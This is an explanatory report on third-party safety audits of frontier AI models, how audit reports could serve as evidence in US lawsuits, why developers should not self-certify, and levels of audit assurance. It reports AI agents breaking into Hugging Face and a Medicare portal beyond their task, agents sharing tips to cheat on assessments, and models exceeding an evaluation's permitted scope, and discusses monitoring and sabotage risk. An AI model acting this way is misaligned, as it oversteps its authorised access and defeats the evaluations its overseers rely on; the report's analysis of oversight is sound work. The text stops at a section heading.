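# Third-Party AI Safety Audits and Their Use as Evidence in Court

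## What is a third-party AI safety audit, and how could one matter in a lawsuit?

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside body checks an AI developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the developer does not publish. The auditor records the scope, method, findings and limits of the work in a signed report. Accountants have long done this for company finances, and testing laboratories do something similar for consumer goods. The practice is new for the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and developers still do most of the safety testing themselves.

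People have begun to sue over injuries they blame on AI systems. In August 2025 the Raine family, whose teenage son had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on coordinating such suits, lists their case with several others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) breaks down the separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026. In cases like these the judge and jurors usually cannot assess the model themselves, and the defendant knows the most about it, so an outside examiner's written findings could help either side.

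### Who does the checking

*Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, classifies checks by who performs them. A first party is generally the supplier, a second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in dealings between the other two. Governments have a separate role where regulations set the requirements.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed itself when it published a Risk Report on its own systems in August 2026. A hospital that tries out a chatbot with its own staff before buying licenses is making a customer's assessment, which may tell it a lot about its own wards but very little about how the developer trained the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made a third-party assessment when it reviewed part of Anthropic's report with access to a private version and other unpublished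 data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that a company reviewing itself has less reason to volunteer.

Some checks don't fit well into any of these categories. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. Each is an outsider to the other, but they compete for the same customers, so they are not fully independent.

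### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

People use these four words loosely, and opposing lawyers will have every reason to exploit that.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have evaluated models before release, and developers fixed some of the problems they found, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how auditing should work. The paper also uses "evaluation" for measurements of the company. Verification is narrower and checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model.

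Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a methodical, evidence-based examination of what an organization does, builds, records and says about itself. Someone qualified carries it out to assure others that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. An audit needs some standard to check against, which might come from a statute, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework, the published document in which it says how it assesses and limits severe risks.

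An audit should examine the company as well as the model. A model can pass every laboratory test while the company forgets to turn on a safeguard in the product or leaves the model's files open to theft. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one component an "abstraction error." Auditors need inside access to avoid this error, and developers have only started to give it. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

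*Frontier AI Auditing* defines full frontier audits so strictly that none existed yet in December 2025. It still counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first audits at the lowest of four proposed assurance levels. An assurance level indicates how much confidence a conclusion deserves, given the examiner's access and effort. Whether a document is an "audit" is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a reader should look at what the examiner did before trusting the label.

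The Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* explains that certification is a third party's formal attestation that a product, process or person meets set requirements. A familiar example is the safety mark that Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing organization, grants to an electrical appliance. An audit may produce a list of faults instead of a certificate. A certificate does not settle anyone's legal position. The international vocabulary standard for this field, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, notes that such an assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees."

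### How a civil suit runs

A civil suit in the United States begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, says how the defendant caused it, and asks for relief, such as money or a court order to stop the harmful conduct (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). State courts, which handle many of the AI cases, follow broadly similar steps.

The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law provides no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. In late November 2026, for example, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims of survivors and victims' families in suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. At this stage the judge assesses the complaint and does not yet weigh evidence, so an audit report matters little, though a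 published one can help a plaintiff make specific allegations.

In September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. The group alleges that roughly 700 agents took part. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research had described a swarm of about that size in their own reports, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

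If the suit survives, discovery follows. Each side must give the other documents and other information about the case, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath in depositions. A plaintiff might obtain an unpublished audit report, an early draft of it, or emails in which the developer and the auditor argued over its wording, unless the developer can claim privilege, a legal right to withhold them. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important fact is genuinely disputed.

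Parties settle the vast majority of viable injury claims before judgment, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A damaging audit report may therefore have its largest effect on the settlement amount, without a court ever ruling on the report.

At trial, the judge applies the rules of evidence to decide what the jurors may see and hear. Ordinary witnesses testify from their own knowledge. Expert witnesses may also give opinions based on specialized training, and in a technical case each side normally hires its own. An auditor might testify in either role, describing what she saw inside the company or explaining what it meant. The jury then decides whether the defendant is responsible and how much it owes, unless both sides waive a jury and leave the decision to the judge. The plaintiff wins by showing that her account is more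 likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Because the standard is modest, a report that is far from conclusive can still change the outcome of a close case.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

The most common claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take proper care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the usual elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognizes. Details vary by state.

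In a hypothetical case, an auditor reports in March that a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm weaken in conversations that last for hours. The developer doesn't change the product. In June, a user talks to the chatbot all night and then injures himself.

Duty is rarely disputed in ordinary negligence cases, because courts now define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, but AI defendants do dispute it. In the Florida litigation, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Much of that argument concerns foreseeability, which van der Merwe and colleagues call "somewhat nebulous and pliable". The March report would make it hard for the developer to say that nobody could have foreseen this type of harm, but it would not show that anyone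 at the company knew about this particular user.

An audit report is most useful on the question of breach. The jury must decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and a dated document from an outsider can show what the defendant knew and which precautions it had in place. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases allege that OpenAI rushed the product to market without adequate safety testing, according to the National Law Review. An independent record of the testing would bear directly on that allegation, whichever side it helped.

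Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits could give developers evidence to support their case in court, but a bad report that a developer ignored will probably hurt it more than a clean report would have protected it. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Compliance is persuasive at best, according to Choi, because an entire industry can lag behind acceptable precautions.

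Causation is harder for the plaintiff. She must show that the injury would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness, and that the link between them is not too remote. The March report establishes a general weakness, but not that the weakness affected the product's behavior that night in June or that the repair would have prevented the injury. Choi expects developers to contest whether the repair would have helped. The product may also have changed since the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of an assessment, so someone will have to show that the version the auditor tested behaved like the version the user talked to.

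An audit report is nearly useless for proving damage, which is shown through medical records and testimony. But negligence requires damage, so even a report that documents appalling practices cannot support a negligence claim if those practices injured no one. In the Hugging Face suit, the plaintiff group says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

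A product-defect claim focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. The Raine plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Test results showing how the model behaved could therefore help the plaintiff even if the developer never saw them, while findings about the company's internal governance would matter less. The difference from negligence is smaller in practice than in theory because, as Choi observes, notions of reasonableness now govern most of products liability too.

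There is also a threshold dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the usual answer was no unless it came inside a physical object. The current suits are testing that answer. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one.

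### True, admissible, persuasive

Whether an audit report is true, whether a court may consider it, and how much it should count are separate questions that are easy to confuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the answers can differ. METR set out to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

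Whether METR's conclusions are true depends on that evidence and on the reasoning from it, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other assessors face similar difficulties. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

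The judge decides whether the report is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all. Among other things, she would ask whether it is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. If she admits the report, the jurors decide how much weight to give it. They might reasonably discount a conclusion whose best support is blacked out, or they might trust it anyway because METR had seen the blacked-out material. Whether the judge admits or excludes the report, her ruling does not establish whether it is accurate. A developer that boasts "the court accepted our audit" may mean only that the jury was allowed to read it.

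As of early December 2026, no known judgment had depended on a frontier AI audit report. Illinois had enacted what DLA Piper (2026) describes as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement does not apply to anyone before January 1, 2028, and a company that newly meets the law's definition of a large frontier developer has at least 90 days before it applies. California and New York regulate frontier developers without requiring independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

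## Why should developers not certify their own safety testing?

Where no law requires an independent audit, most assurances that a frontier model is safe come from the company that sells it. A developer would be reckless not to test its own models, but certifying the results is different, because customers, regulators and eventually jurors who rely on a certificate accept its conclusion without redoing the work. They therefore need to know how likely the signer was to report bad news.

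### How an honest certificate can mislead

Developers should not certify their own safety testing because they have a financial incentive to finish it quickly. A developer earns nothing from a model until release, and a competitor may release first, so the people who judge mixed test results know what another month of testing would cost. One plaintiff alleges that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, squeezed months of safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team (Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)). Those allegations are unproved. But a certificate based on a week of testing could be accurate and still rest on much less evidence than its readers assume.

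The developer also chooses the tests and the pass mark. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide much of what it contains. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, who describes the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

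Safety tests are noisy, so a developer that controls them can bias the results by examining failures more closely than passes, as a team that hopes to ship will tend to do. Suppose a safeguard is defective, and any single test has a 70% chance of revealing the defect. One test would let the safeguard through 30% of the time. Now suppose the team treats a failure as a probable glitch in the test, adjusts the setup and tries again, up to three tries in all, but accepts the first pass. If the tries are independent, the defective safeguard gets through 1 − 0.7³ of the time, or about 66%. This can happen even if each adjustment is reasonable, because tests of AI models do have glitches.

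High scores can also be wrong because models cheat. In an incident that became public in September 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site and used it to swap tips for cheating on OpenAI's assessment tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Somebody has to investigate suspiciously good results, and a developer has less reason to do so than a skeptic.

Outsiders usually can't correct any of this because they don't see it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A reader of the certificate in the example above couldn't count the failed tries.

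Finally, the developer decides what to publish and when. A company that would never suppress a bad result may still delay announcing it until it fully understands it, but will seldom feel the same need to delay a good one. Voluntary promises to disclose do not remove this discretion. In its policy on disclosing security flaws it finds in other organizations' software, OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from the policy and states that it does not "form the basis for reliance by any party." This is ordinary legal caution, but it still means that outsiders should not rely on the policy.

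All these pressures favor a clean certificate, so they don't cancel out. A merely careless tester would sometimes be too harsh.

### The case for self-assessment

The developer's own staff know the most about the model because they trained it and hold the logs. They can also run experiments that nobody else can afford. In October 2026, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data for possible misbehavior by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Internal testers can also find and repair a weak safeguard on the same day, without negotiating a contract first.

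Secrecy is also a serious concern, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals, and every additional person who holds it could leak it. Outside tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cybersecurity evaluation.

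Defenders of self-assessment can also point out that a developer that misstates its test results risks lawsuits, and that SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework. A company with billions of dollars at stake arguably has more to lose from a false statement than a small auditing firm does.

Knowledge, speed and secrecy are good reasons for the developer to run tests, but much weaker reasons for it to certify the conclusion. A developer can share what it knows with auditors, as Anthropic has done by giving METR's staff access to its internal systems. It can protect secrets by letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on its premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues suggest. The public could then read a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, reads the full one.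 Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. If a developer won't show part of its work to any outsider, the auditor can say so and leave that part out of the conclusion.

A stronger version of the argument that developers know their systems best is that an outsider who doesn't understand the system may approve whatever the company's engineers tell her, which adds expense and gives readers false comfort. The shortage of qualified auditors makes this danger worse. But this is a reason to require competent auditors rather than accept self-certification, because a developer has an interest in the result however well it knows the system.

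If every update needed outside approval before release, people might go on using a faulty version for weeks. A developer could release urgent repairs immediately as long as it didn't claim that the old certificate covered the new version. The model people are using would then have no current certificate until the new version was reviewed. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring, with extra reviews after major changes, which would shorten those gaps.

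Exposure to lawsuits is the only one of these advantages that directly supports self-certification. If false certificates reliably led to ruinous damages, a developer's signature would be credible. But someone outside the company first has to discover the falsehood, and an injured person has to connect it to her injury. Most viable claims then settle, often without a public finding. Courts may also accept an organization's claim that its own software is reliable, as English courts did for years when the Post Office prosecuted branch operators using data from its Horizon accounting system. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to test carefully, but it also discourages the company from writing down what it finds, because plaintiffs can obtain internal test reports in discovery.

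Self-certification works well enough when a failure does little harm and the buyer can easily notice it. Manufacturers of many low-risk products in the European Union, for example, sign their own declarations that the products meet the rules, which saves everyone money. The most capable AI models meet neither condition.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have long let manufacturers do part of the certification work, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous that can be. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX two years before the second crash.

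Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some situations. A fault in a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could activate it.

The FAA delegated part of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, World of Aviation reported. Selected Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, checked parts of the design against federal rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA kept the power to grant or refuse the certificate, but its office for overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

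An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors attributed this to communication gaps and to guidance that dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. They also found that the program delegating FAA work to Boeing employees did not ensure that those employees were independent enough.

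The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. It describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot considered this result catastrophic, but according to the committee, Boeing did not report it to the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react much faster, and it had made reacting harder by removing references to MCAS from their materials.

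The committee's main themes included a "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation," its term for the position of employees who served both Boeing and the FAA. It also described how pressure to keep up with a rival Airbus aircraft led Boeing to cut costs and protect the production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing replied that it had learned "many hard lessons" and had cooperated fully with the committee, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

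Democratic staff wrote the House report, so a reader might discount its angrier language. The inspector general's findings don't have this problem and are enough to support the argument.

According to the inspector general, Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations, and the House committee concluded that the regulations themselves must be flawed. A product can therefore pass the required checks and still be deadly, a possibility that a lawyer defending an AI developer will want jurors to overlook.

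The FAA was an outside check on Boeing, so the case does not show that having one is enough to protect passengers. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An outside reviewer needs information, competence and some willingness to say no. Still, Boeing worked under detailed federal rules, and a regulator could refuse its certificate. An AI developer that certifies itself against its own framework faces neither constraint when it signs.

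### A disputed departure from a safety framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards against models that act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

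OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan reports that the company said the model didn't need the safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only when high cybersecurity risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. It had also put other protections in place, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the riskiest capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

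The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

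The violation remains an allegation, and OpenAI's reading of the rule might be right. But OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests, and that its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted the ambiguous sentence, picked the tests and judged the outcome, all for a model it wanted to release. An independent auditor might have reached the same answer but would have had less reason to prefer it, and a court could give the auditor's reading more credit.

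### The Medicare portal

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about a judgment made before release. The basic facts are much better established for a breach in Australia, which concerns what a developer tells others after something has gone wrong.

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was not a public product and lacked the safeguards one would usually have. It retrieved non-public files, and OpenAI later acknowledged in a notice to the government that the agent had also created a small test file on the server.

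Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there didn't see the message until the next afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

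For most of the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. The last nine days of the delay were the government's fault. In between, for at least 29 days, people at OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a government system and did not tell that government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying people. He apologized, called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to notify people even with partial information. His explanation is believable, and it fits the worry that a developer may delay disclosure in good faith. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, both companies acknowledged at the hearing that companies could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities.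 Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. Kwon testified that Altman didn't know about it, although others in the company did. Altman could have signed a statement in good faith that day saying he knew of no such incident. An executive's sincere statement is weak evidence unless someone has checked whether employees report such incidents to the executive.

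On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* offers an innocent explanation: under the framework, incidents affecting third parties are reported more slowly for security reasons. Even so, readers of the six reports would not have known that another incident had yet to be published.

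OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive and later called the direct effects minor, but the government has not published its full review. Whether OpenAI broke Australian law is unresolved. The company had not certified this agent as safe for anyone, so the episode is evidence about control over disclosure but not directly about false certificates.

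The incident is also evidence for internal testing, because OpenAI's own review found the breach after the Australian government had missed it. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. An auditor limited to public information would have found nothing, but one who could read OpenAI's incident records in August could have asked why nobody had called the Australian government.

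OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training tests. It told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The parliamentary committee still recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from, according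 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

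## What can an auditor examine, and how sure can it be?

An auditor's confidence depends mostly on what the developer lets it see and how long it has to look. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The basic steps of an audit are familiar from other industries, though.

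### An audit from start to finish

Suppose that the developer of the hypothetical chatbot whose self-harm safeguards weaken in long conversations had asked for an audit of those safeguards.

The claim that a chatbot "handles self-harm safely" is too vague to check. The auditor and the developer would have to turn it into a claim such as "in conversations of up to six hours, the version on sale directs users who express suicidal intent to crisis help at least 99% of the time, and an employee reads every automatic alert within a day." Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their questions, measurements and pass marks before they see any results, which keeps them from quietly retrying a failed test until it passes.

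The auditor and developer next agree on access, and their contract should list the model versions, records and people the auditor may see. If the developer refuses something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable inference, as financial auditors do. Some caution by the developer is reasonable, because attackers target auditors too. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

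The auditor then reads test logs, incident reports, release checklists and notes from the meetings where managers approved the product. A written policy shows what managers intended, but employees may not have followed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier AI developers, acknowledges this weakness in reviews that rely on documents.

Interviews help the auditor find out what happened. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. In the chatbot case, an engineer might mention that her team switched off the alerts for a week because there were too many. An auditor with only the documents might never think to look for that week.

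An auditor can rerun the developer's own tests to check whether the developer reported the results correctly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who do this often find subtle but important problems, such as coding errors or results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. But a rerun repeats the flaws of a badly designed test. If the developer only tried ten-minute conversations, a perfect replication would miss any failure that starts in the third hour. The auditor therefore also needs the freedom to design new tests.

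The auditor also has to check that internal controls operated, since employees may not follow a company's written procedures. In this example, she would pick old alerts at random and look up when somebody opened each one. If employees missed 5% of all alerts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that they missed. If they missed 1%, the chance falls to about 45%. Both figures assume that the auditor draws the sample, because a developer that chose the alerts could leave out the missed ones.

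Before finishing, the auditor shows a draft to the developer, who can correct errors, supply missing evidence and object to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include those objections where appropriate. At this stage, a developer can influence a report without changing any fact in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without human permission. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also let any company withdraw partway through without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

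Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. "We found no evidence that the safeguards fail in long conversations" is true whether the auditor tested 10,000 long conversations or none. A useful opinion therefore states which version the auditor tested, how and when, and what the auditor could not examine, regardless of what a statute requires.

### What each kind of access allows

Anyone can test a public product, and that is often enough to prove a failure. An outsider who gets a chatbot to encourage suicide needs no inside access to show that it happened, but she can't show why it happened or whether the company knew. She also can't test models that the company uses only internally. For example, the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

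Deeper access usually starts with versions of the model that lack the normal safety filters, along with its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An auditor can then estimate what would happen if the filters failed. With the model's weights (its internal parameters), she could also retrain it slightly to see whether hidden abilities surface. Even with complete access to the model, though, she could not tell whether anyone at the company reads the alerts at night.

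Internal records let an auditor judge whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be correct. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR did not review whether Anthropic was justified in leaving the underlying non-public evidence out of its report.

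Auditors learn most when they can combine records with staff interviews over a long period. To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR interviewed employees and analyzed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider could hardly have measured this from public releases, but even with this access, METR's team disagreed about parts of the answer.

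When an auditor gets deep access, the developer will want to keep more of the evidence secret, so outsiders can check less of the audit. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in that assessment but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic is now setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to make redactions, but they can challenge these publicly.

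Working alongside employees for months may also make an auditor less willing to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They use "black-box" for access that only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs, "white-box" for full access to the model's internals, and "gray-box" for access somewhere in between. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

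| Level | Time | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, key staff | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
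| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Sloppy practices, cherry-picked test results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
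| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, she largely accepts what the company tells her. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. Only the top two levels address deliberate deception. If a plaintiff accuses a developer of hiding a dangerous model, a clean AAL-1 report is therefore weak evidence against the accusation, however competent the auditor was.

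Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and suggest this group might include any company that came within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year.

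METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. METR's current access at Anthropic looks deeper than AAL-1 requires, but it falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic does not let METR examine its model architecture.

### How developers describe outside assessment

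In a publication based on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of third-party assessment. An outside assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning. She may test the developer's safety claims with her own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or she may provide expertise the developer's staff lack, for example in biological weapons.

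These services are quite different, and a developer that announces "outside experts tested our model" could mean any of them. A biologist who helps design a test does valuable work, but she is closer to a temporary colleague than an auditor. The Forum recognizes part of this distinction and states that its account does not cover broader auditing practices.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum about many of the practical problems. Both want assessors to exercise independent judgment, and both recognize that an assessment describes only one point in time. They disagree more about who is in charge. In the Forum's account, developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate," at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, to supplement internal safety processes, not replace them. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to set the criteria, widen the inquiry when something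 looks wrong, and examine the whole company.

The developers have a point about efficiency, since a model far below any dangerous threshold probably doesn't need months of outside testing. But a developer that decides when an assessment is appropriate can also decide that an awkward question isn't worth asking, so the Forum's arrangement gives outsiders much less reason to be confident.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

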